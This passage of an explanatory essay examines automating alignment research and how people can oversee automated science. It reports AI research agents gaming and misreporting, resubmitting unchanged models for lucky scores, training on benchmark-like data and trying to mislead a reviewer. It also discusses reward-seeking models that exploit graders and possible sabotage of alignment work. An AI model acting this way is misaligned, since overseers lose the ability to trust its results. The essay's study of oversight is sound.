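The agents' own choices of method were narrow, much like the repeated topics in Fujimura's runs. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on published work. When the team accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, benchmark scores were as good or better. On Petri, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

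### The checks on the researchers

A monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and flagged 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. If the scoring errors follow a bell curve, the best of ten identical submissions will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations too high. In ten methods, the agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan (in some methods it did more than one of these). Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the team reported none of them as a winning method.

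The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and reviewed the suspected cheating, so the researcher and its checkers could share blind spots. CrossAudit, which requires an auditor from a different company, would not have allowed this arrangement. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models.

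People controlled problem selection and objective specification, since they had picked the failures, written the rules and built the hidden test. Agents controlled the search for methods. Verification was mostly automatic, although people had designed it and kept part of it where the agents could not access it. The short papers were supposed to let a person understand any method, but reading all 1,601 at ten minutes each would take nearly seven working weeks.

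### Training a more capable successor

Developers may eventually want a current model to align a stronger one. To try this, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. This version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

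The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That figure overstates the agent's advantage, because the experiment covered ten known failures, while production training must also address many others, such as political bias.

The check was also weaker than in the main experiment, where Petri had served as a separate test. This time the agent was trying to raise the model's Petri score, and the comparison with the released model also used Petri. The team rejected any solution that made the model better at recognizing tests, more likely to refuse harmless requests, or much worse on one of the ten failures. Even so, the 65% is a score on the agent's own target, and a different audit might give a lower figure.

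### Failures that have no measure yet

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* first appeared on Anthropic's blog. Its later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. This is a large restriction because some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, and without one, the agents have no score to improve.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest using AI here too. A forecasting model could analyze earlier generations of AI and predict which failures will appear in the next one. Another system could turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. But this would hand AI part of objective specification, and someone would still have to decide whether the test captured the failure that worried people.

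Current models do not seem ready for that work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is one organization's judgment of what it needs, but it concerns the same step that people had kept in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment.

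Reward-seeking is an example of a new failure that is hard to measure. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case, in which researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, and nobody could have seen the difference while the coin stayed there. Likewise, Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended goal behave identically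 whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. More tests under that condition cannot tell the two models apart.

Højmark and colleagues therefore separated the two goals by training the model on invented documents, which made it believe that the grader rewards answers that conflict with what users or developers want. For example, the documents might describe a grader that prefers short answers and users who prefer long ones. The researchers can then count how often the model's answers match each preference.

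Versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run sided with the grader more often than earlier versions did. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The result shows that reinforcement learning, which developers use to make models better at research, can strengthen the tendency to favour the grader. It does not show how strong that tendency is in the released o3 or in a newer model with safety training.

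People who specify an objective may need more than a well-chosen score. Even if the grader scores every training example correctly, the model can still learn to follow the grader instead of the intended objective, and the difference appears only when the grader is wrong. An automated researcher that had learned this would do good work while its evaluator measured the right thing, then exploit the evaluator's first serious flaw, so its good record would not protect against the failure.

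Checking has to change too, because a useful test needs cases where the score and the real goal disagree, and someone has to know the real goal well enough to construct them. A test for one motive can also miss others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

### Is alignment research harder to automate safely?

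Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The plan could fail because the first system secretly sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a solution. They argue that it could also fail with honest systems that produce plausible solutions, because the research and the safety assessment based on it might look compelling but contain serious errors that nobody notices. Unlike a failure to find any solution, this failure would leave people believing that they had succeeded.

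The argument is that alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks, which lack a clear standard of success, and that many of these are hard for people to supervise. On this view, the research will therefore contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones because extra reviewers may not catch them. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, all three will miss only 0.8%. If they all miss the same 20%, together they still miss 20%. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and people who learned the field from the same papers as the model may share some of them.

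The errors could also build up. If each generation has an independent 95% chance of passing on a sound assessment, the chance that ten in a row are sound is about 60%. The real odds could be better, since a later generation might find an earlier mistake, or worse, since one bad assessment makes the next more likely to be bad.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept much of this but reply that not all alignment research is fuzzy. In their study, benchmarks that people chose in advance determined whether a fix worked, rather than open-ended human judgment, so they consider such work comparatively safe to automate. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the field can be made testable in this way. They give examples of work that can't be yet, such as developing methods for supervising systems on tasks that people cannot judge, or for getting a model to reveal what it knows.

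Another reply is that not automating alignment research is also risky. Wen and colleagues write that the field has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. If developers automate the work that makes AI more capable but leave alignment to people, alignment will probably fall behind. This is a good reason to automate some alignment research, but it doesn't make the results trustworthy. Even with automation, alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, whereas some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days.

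People also make systematic errors, such as the mistaken assumption about ordered crystals at A-Lab. But outside chemists who had not worked with A-Lab's database caught that error within weeks. If most alignment researchers were AI systems trained in similar ways, fewer critics would come from outside.

The case against automating all of alignment research looks stronger than the case against automating a search for fixes. In the August experiment, the agents did well on failures that people had already defined and could test in several independent ways. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about earlier work, when people are still trying to understand what the failure is, and the experiment did not test that.

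### How fast the work is moving

METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks models can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

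The models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. Newsroom America reports that they failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI does in ordinary research. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, these forecasts give a time horizon 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because everyday work is messier than a benchmark.

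AI is nonetheless speeding up research inside the leading companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

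Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace of AI progress implies for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, so if computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas run out first. The model is very simple and the estimate very uncertain, but it is close to the speedup of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

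A tenfold speedup would make human review harder. A weekly meeting that used to cover a week of someone's work would have to cover about ten weeks' worth. Reviewers could use AI to summarize the work, but they would then be relying on the systems whose work they were reviewing.

### What people still decide

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still choose the priorities, decide which ideas and findings deserve more work, and have the final say on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system.

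On this account, people keep problem selection and the final judgment of results. Someone also has to specify the objective, because an intern needs a well-defined task. The company does not claim the arrangement is permanent, and it describes who has the authority to decide but not how well those people understand what they approve. Other forecasts leave even less for people to do. Lermen (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in May 2026 estimated a 60% chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen also cites interviews in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

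Outsiders can check the companies' accounts only to a limited extent. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that the company's staff survey was too small and coarse to be very informative, and that its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had since appeared.

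For the October assessment, Anthropic gave METR far more access but kept the right to remove confidential information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing. Readers can learn that METR thinks AI is probably driving the acceleration, but they can't see most of its reasons.

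## What experiments on human supervisors show

When a company such as OpenAI gives people the final say over automated research, this works only if those people can still judge the research. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel, Du and Eyal, 2026) makes the same point about laboratories, where keeping scientists meaningfully engaged is harder than keeping them present. Engineers have studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms for decades. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) summarizes a talk in which Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many of the supposedly new problems of overseeing AI are old ones.

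### The operator who only watches

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at what happens to industrial plant operators and pilots once a computer does most of the work. Designers often see the operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can. This usually leaves the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

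Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice. The expert also takes over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades, and people acquire it mainly by making decisions and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have.

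Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a computer often gets the job because it makes better decisions than the operator, who then has to judge whether those decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Research partly avoids this problem because a result can be much easier to check than to find. A chemist could measure the conductivity of the electrolyte that formed, even though no chemist could have sorted through the 32 million candidates by hand. The problem remains when checking takes the same judgment as the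 original work, as when someone has to decide which of two research proposals is more promising.

One remedy is to have operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or practice on a simulator. A laboratory could similarly have its scientists do some analyses themselves. People get the least practice with the most reliable systems, so those systems may need the largest training budgets.

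People who never had the skill are in a worse position. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who used AI to write software. Those who did not understand the subject well enough could not detect the AI's mistakes. Some accepted code without checking it when it seemed to work, and found the errors only when the program ran, by which time they took more work to fix. These are students' own accounts, so they cannot show whether using AI kept the students from learning.

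### Which stage to hand over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that machines can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. In a hospital, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the drug. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

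Later experiments compared different degrees of automation (DOA). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, people performed better while the automation worked but worse when it failed and they had to take over. They called this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a failure.

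The harm was greatest when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. A likely reason is that people who still choose the actions keep track of what is going on. But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments also used students, and a rank correlation does not show how much worse people performed.

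Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for this trade-off with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The operators followed procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Jamieson and Skraaning found no support for the trade-off, and by their measure, more automation improved the operators' awareness of the situation.

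Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong failure. A valve in the simulated plant stuck while the support system kept working, and a working support system may well help people deal with a stuck valve. They add that the experiment had only eight crews per condition, and that operators rated themselves as more out of the loop as automation increased. This is a good defence of the theory, but it does not show that the theory holds for experts in real workplaces, which Wickens and colleagues accept is still an open question.

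The stages fit research only loosely. Choosing a question and defining success are decisions. Verification is mostly analysis, followed by a decision to accept or reject the result. Taken literally, the meta-analysis would imply that machines should analyse results while people keep making the decisions.

There are good reasons not to take the comparison with research literally. An operator's goal, such as keeping a plant stable, is fixed in advance, so these experiments had no equivalent of problem selection. In the tests of performance after a failure, the automation had stopped completely and people knew they had to take over. A flawed research system keeps producing results, and the bad ones may look just like the good ones. One stage can also contain others. To verify a single powder, A-Lab's software had to collect an X-ray pattern, analyse it and decide what it showed. The experiments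 do suggest that people who stop making a kind of decision will find it hard to start again at short notice, but they don't show which step of research matters most.

### Scientists checking with AI help

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results and find errors in the code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight. The AI-led teams reproduced 37% of the results. The AI-assisted teams did about as well as the human-only teams on most measures, but AI assistance was associated with finding fewer major errors.

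The experiment used a version of ChatGPT from 2025 or earlier. A current model would probably find more errors by itself, but it is less clear that it would make its users more alert.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, may explain the missed errors. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for those who got 10 and 45% for those who got 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. An AI system's verdict on a paper is far more persuasive than a wheel, usually with good reason. Brodeur and colleagues' result does not prove that anchoring was the cause, since the teams may have spent their time differently. Reviewers can guard against anchoring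 with little effort by recording their own judgment before they see the machine's. The researchers who scored proposals for the *TASTE* benchmark took a similar precaution against influencing each other, scoring alone before they compared notes.

### Checks that cannot fail

A check is useful only if its result would be different when something is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 attempts to supervise a coding agent whose work contained a silent defect, an error that produces no warning. It recorded what people asked the agent, which programs they ran and what they changed. Many natural checks, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own code, would not necessarily have exposed the defect. People could have found it by reading the code or by trying an input chosen to reveal it. Some saw evidence of the defect but still failed to deal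 with it. People supervised better in the second round, so supervision is at least partly a learnable skill.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes a study in which 36 participants felt confident while missing silent defects because they ran generic checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how to present an agent's record of its steps to the people checking it. An improved display made people more confident in their decisions but not meaningfully more accurate. A laboratory that judged its oversight by reviewers' confidence would have counted this display as a success.

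*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) distinguishes checks that stay within the exchange with the AI, such as running its code or asking it to explain itself, from checks that bring in an independent comparison. Only 2% of scientists' descriptions of how they check AI-written code mentioned review by another person, and 3% mentioned automated testing. The real rates are probably higher, because people don't list everything they do. The right amount of checking also depends on the task, since a wrong statistical assumption is harder to notice than a mislabelled plot.

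### Reviewers who see only the output

Many mistakes in code don't show in the output. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites Tambon and colleagues, who found that 35% of AI-generated code was less robust than human-written code. More than 90% of the weaknesses came from missing conditional checks, such as a test for an empty or impossible value. A program without such a test can run normally and produce a plausible but wrong number. Current models write better code than those of 2025, but a reader who sees only the number is no better able to catch the remaining mistakes. The auditor in Luo and colleagues' experiment likewise did no better than chance until it could see the logs and code.

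Human reviewers often don't look at the code even when they can. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews, some written by AI, of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for reading the papers' code. One wrote that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code", and that if the AI was right about the code, the paper's core data were basically wrong. Another thought an AI criticism was probably correct but had not read all of the code, and a third used Claude Code to check a criticism.

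AI reviewers can therefore find errors that people would have missed. But someone still has to decide whether each criticism is right, and some of these experts were already leaving part of that judgment to another AI system.

### When signing without looking makes sense

Inattention and poor tools can cause rubber-stamping, but a sensible supervisor may also do it deliberately, as in the economic model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). The paper defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. The agent's power in this model comes from knowing more than the supervisor, whereas in the agenda-setter model it came from choosing what to propose, even to a director who understood the proposal perfectly.

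A supervisor and an agent each investigate a set of possible projects. The supervisor has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability *e*.

- The supervisor is informed, with probability E, and picks the project she likes best.
- The supervisor is uninformed but the agent is informed, with probability (1 − E)e. The agent proposes its own favourite and the supervisor approves it.
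- Neither is informed, with probability (1 − E)(1 − e), and nothing goes ahead.

The supervisor approves in the second case because the agent's favourite is, on average, worth something to her, while a project picked blindly could be very harmful. Suppose a research director has 40 hours a week, receives 100 proposals and needs two hours to understand each one. She can understand 20 of them, so E = 0.2. If the agent is informed 90% of the time, it effectively decides (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72% of the time, although the director signs every project. With 400 proposals, E falls to 0.05 and the agent's share rises to about 86%, without any change in the rules or the agent's rights.

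The model also explains why supervisors check good systems less. Let B be the value to the supervisor of her favourite project, and let α be the fraction of B that she can expect from the agent's favourite. Her expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort

so raising E is worth (1 − αe)B per unit, before the cost of the extra effort. With e = 0.9, this is 0.55B if α is 0.5, but only 0.19B if α is 0.9. A supervisor who trusts the agent's aims has much less reason to investigate. If she believes that α is 0.9 and it is really 0.5, she will underestimate the value of checking by almost two thirds, and checking less gives her fewer chances to discover the mistake.

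The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model admits when it knows nothing, but a language model may produce a fluent proposal anyway. A director who cannot tell the difference would then approve 80% of the time, and one in ten of those approvals would rest on a guess. A human agent also investigates less if the boss is likely to overrule the result, which gives the boss some reason to supervise lightly. That reason is weaker for an AI system, which has no obvious need for such encouragement. Aghion and Tirole also assume that supervisors know whether they are informed, but the people who missed silent defects thought they were informed.

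Uninformed supervisors can still have some control. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant of their model in which one of the agent's possible projects would harm the supervisor, and the agent can supply evidence that she can verify without effort. She can then refuse to sign until the evidence rules out the harmful project. A laboratory could do the same by requiring a machine-checked proof, or a test on data the agent has never seen, before anyone reads the proposal. This doesn't work if the supervisor has too little time to insist on it. Aghion and Tirole observe that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they only get involved once it arrives.

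### Twenty checks on a thousand results

A supervisor who can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose a system produces 1,000 results, of which 50, or 5%, are flawed, and people check 20. If every check is perfect, the chance of finding at least one flaw is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If 5% of results are flawed, checking 20 of them perfectly gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one flaw. If each check catches only half of the flaws, the chance of finding a flaw in any one result is 2.5%, and the chance of finding at least one in 20 falls to 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw, people would need to check 59 results with perfect checks, or 119 with checks that catch half.

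Twenty perfect checks would also find only one of the 50 flaws on average. That discovery could lead to the rest if a single bug caused them all. But if the flaws are unrelated, 30 would remain even if all 20 checks each found a different flaw.

Sampling works better for judging a system than for certifying its results. If the system produced 10,000 results with the same 5% flaw rate, 20 perfect checks would still have about a 64% chance of finding a problem, but they would miss nearly all of the 500 flawed results. Rare flaws are harder to find. If only 0.5% of results were flawed, 20 perfect checks would have less than a 10% chance of finding one, so sampling would offer little protection if a single flawed result could do serious harm.

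People usually don't know what share of flaws their checks catch, but they can measure it by planting errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) did this in an experiment that had machine-learning researchers look for errors deliberately added to an agent-written paper. A laboratory could regularly plant known errors in its own review queue. The planted errors would also give reviewers something to find, since about 60% of batches would turn up nothing in the example with imperfect checks. Bainbridge warned against making a control system fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors in a review queue should do less damage if reviewers know about the practice and someone removes the errors afterwards.

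### How the work grows

The three control points need human attention at different rates. People choose a broad direction once for each research programme, define success once for each task, and check every result. Suppose a laboratory runs five programmes of ten tasks each, and each task produces 20 results. Choosing a direction takes eight hours, defining success takes four, and checking a result takes one. These invented figures show how the hours people spend change when the laboratory's output grows tenfold in different ways.

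| Human hours | At first | Ten times the results per task | Ten times the tasks per programme | Ten times the programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions | 40 | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Defining success | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Checking every result | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Checking every result takes ten times as long in all three cases, whereas choosing broad directions takes longer only if the laboratory starts new programmes. If people also choose each specific question, that work grows with the number of tasks. Defining success can take less time than the table indicates when tasks share an objective, or much more when nobody has defined success before, as with the Yang–Mills theorem.

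Verification can also take less human work. With a proof checker, people only have to read the statement being proved, and one reading is enough for any number of attempted proofs. With sampling, 59 checks in each programme would take 295 hours in the first three columns, however many results each task produced, but most of the flaws would remain.

A third option is to send people only the doubtful cases. The number they must review depends on how well the system separates its good results from its bad ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 results.

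## Proposals for dividing research between people and machines

People can't check everything that automated research produces, so they have to choose which decisions to keep. Scientists, philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several ways to divide the work. Most of these proposals would leave the choice of questions and the final conclusions to people, but for different reasons, some of which would no longer apply if AI became better at research. The proposals also differ in how easily an outsider could tell whether a laboratory was following them.

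### A test that assumes AI is the better researcher

Heidari and Mohseni ask what people should still do in research, assuming that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. Their argument therefore does not depend on the flaws of current models, as some advice on using AI in research does. They argue that one essential aim of science is lasting human understanding of the world, in the service of human ends. An archive of correct results that nobody could explain would not achieve this aim.

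From this aim they derive a test with two parts:

- **Human understanding.** People may hand a task to AI only if scientists, as a community, remain able to explain, defend and challenge the resulting claims on their own, and don't lose the skills this takes.
- **Human direction.** Accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Understanding can be spread across many people. A biologist may rely on a statistical method without being able to derive it, because a statistician can explain it, answer criticism and teach it to others. People also share the work of directing research. Institutions and the communities it affects set its goals and uses, while researchers are responsible for hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

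Heidari and Mohseni apply the test to each phase of research and offer the results as defaults that fields can adapt.

| Phase | What AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest questions and hypotheses | The choice, with a named researcher who can give reasons for it |
| Choosing a method | Suggest methods and criticize the researchers' choice | The choice, once they understand the method well enough to judge it |
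| Investigation | Depends on the field; in a literature review, find and screen papers | The parts that produce understanding, such as an ethnographer's contact with participants |
| Validation | Check that results reproduce, generate test cases, find and fix errors | An understanding of the work and of any fix that affects the results |
| Interpretation | Offer alternative readings | The final judgment of what the results mean |
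| Writing | Expand and polish an argument, give feedback | The argument itself and the ability to defend every claim |
| Evaluation by others | Check statistics, code and references; replicate studies | The judgment of the central argument, and criticism after publication |
| Training | Help more as trainees become competent | Skill-building work, which trainees first do without AI |

The rules are strictest for trainees because a community loses its skills if new members never learn them. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help later understood it less well and were worse at debugging than people who learned it without AI. The help also did not save them significant time.

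### Why reproducing a result is easy to delegate

Heidari and Mohseni allow the most delegation in validation, by which they mean researchers' own check that their results reproduce. Rerunning an analysis can confirm a result but doesn't by itself teach anyone why it holds, so people lose little understanding when a machine does it. Choosing a question, by contrast, requires judging what people care about. Interpreting the results is how researchers come to understand them, and if AI did it, they would have to trust its account of what the results mean.

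Delegating validation to AI seems to conflict with the cases where weak verification did the most damage, but validation in this sense is only a small part of verification. For example, a rerun would not have exposed The AI Scientist's invented data. Someone also has to ask whether the data and method can support the claim, and Heidari and Mohseni leave that to researchers and human reviewers. They also allow validation to be delegated only if the researchers already understand the work. If AI also did the investigation, a successful check verifies the result without helping the researchers understand it.

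They also take the quality of the machine's check for granted, since they assume that AI outperforms people. A laboratory using current systems would need separate evidence that the check works, for example from testing whether it catches errors planted on purpose.

Heidari and Mohseni would test researchers' understanding in examinations, job talks, grant panels and replies to reviewers, where people have to defend their work without AI. They propose this because outsiders can't see whether a researcher chose a question or accepted the one that an AI system had ranked first. These tests would expose an author who doesn't understand a paper, but not one who understands it and let AI choose the question.

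Heidari wrote the thesis, outline and first draft without AI, but the wording of the two-part test came from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes. Readers know this only because Heidari disclosed it, which shows how little a finished text reveals about how it was written.

### The cost of slower science

If AI working alone could cure a disease sooner, insisting on human-led research would lead to more deaths. For example, if the disease kills 100,000 people a year and human involvement delays the cure by six months, about 50,000 people would die during the delay.

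Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test limits what scientists may call understood, not what people may use, so doctors could prescribe a treatment that AI had found as soon as it passed clinical trials.

This is a good answer for a drug that AI has already found, but not when human involvement slows the search itself. For those cases, Heidari and Mohseni propose an exception that would let AI do the investigation and interpretation alone. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives would have to approve the exception democratically. Researchers would have to disclose the exception and give the results priority for later study.

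A democratic decision might take too long in an emergency, and a laboratory racing a rival could easily persuade itself that its stakes were exceptional. Under the exception, Heidari and Mohseni would postpone the understanding their test requires, but people would still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

### An AI that knows what people value

Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that proposes research agendas, but they argue that even a correct prediction of what people would choose lacks the authority of a decision those people make themselves. They accept that an AI system that understood everyone's values might choose research questions better than scientists and funders, who now choose most of them with little input from the people affected. But even if a computer could predict an election with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote. People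 also form their values partly through debate, so there may be no settled preference to predict.

The reply works best for broad priorities, such as how to divide money between cancer and climate research. The public could sensibly debate those priorities, but it won't debate which of 15 satellite-mapping studies to run. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many routine choices if they set the standards and keep real authority to refuse. Their argument therefore supports human control of the research area much more strongly than human choice of every specific question.

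### Who asks the question

In *AI and authorship*, Branas and Levine (2026) propose that only people define the original objective and the initial research question, assess the quality of the data, make the final judgment of the evidence and write the final conclusions. AI could generate hypotheses, help to design studies, write code, analyse data and test whether results reproduce.

Their main reason is that science corrects itself because many people approach a problem independently and in different ways. If they all rely on similar systems trained on similar data, their work will become more alike. The repeated topics in Fujimura's runs fit this concern. Branas and Levine also argue that machines "fundamentally recycle" what they learned in training. That is hard to reconcile with the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which contains a completely new construction. But people had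 posed that problem, so the proof doesn't show that AI can find good questions.

These reasons may weaken as AI improves. Heidari and Mohseni point out that more capable systems might deliberately vary their assumptions and methods, so they base their case for people choosing research questions on authority instead.

The line is also hard to apply. Branas and Levine allow AI to generate hypotheses but not ideas, and to validate data but not to assess its quality. Two honest laboratories could easily classify the same work differently. Authors would have to disclose which tools they used, when and for what, but readers could not confirm where a research question came from.

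The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) warns that questions may get priority because AI can work on them, rather than because experts consider them important. It grew out of a conference of about 60 people in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics* counted more than 130 signatories in June. The undated *Signatories* list on the declaration's website has 4,443.

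The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their tools and says that human authors alone are responsible for correct arguments and complete citations, but it doesn't reserve particular tasks for people. It also suggests that mathematical organizations could require people to describe the central arguments of AI-generated results. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) reports that following the declaration's principles improved its authors' understanding of their subject. This is encouraging, but they chose to follow the declaration and judged its effect themselves.

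Outsiders can easily check whether papers follow some of these rules, such as including a section on AI use. The declaration also calls for mathematical results to appear in peer-reviewed publications, and outsiders could see that OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October did not meet this requirement. But the company had never agreed to it, and the declaration acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions.

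### Approving assumptions and phases

Other proposals give people something specific to approve. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* proposes that people approve each assumption behind an agent's argument, since Lean cannot judge assumptions. Over eight runs, Lean checked the agents' work 130 times and people reviewed it 27 times. Seven of the runs needed more than one human review, which suggests that the researchers sent work back. The team published the full traces, so outsiders can see what people accepted and rejected. Most of the other proposals offer less, though a trace can't show how carefully someone considered an assumption before approving it.

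The experiment measured how much people had to read, but not how often they would notice a bad assumption. They also had to read the assumptions as Lean code, which few scientists can do. The team expects future researchers to need fluency in Lean or a similar language.

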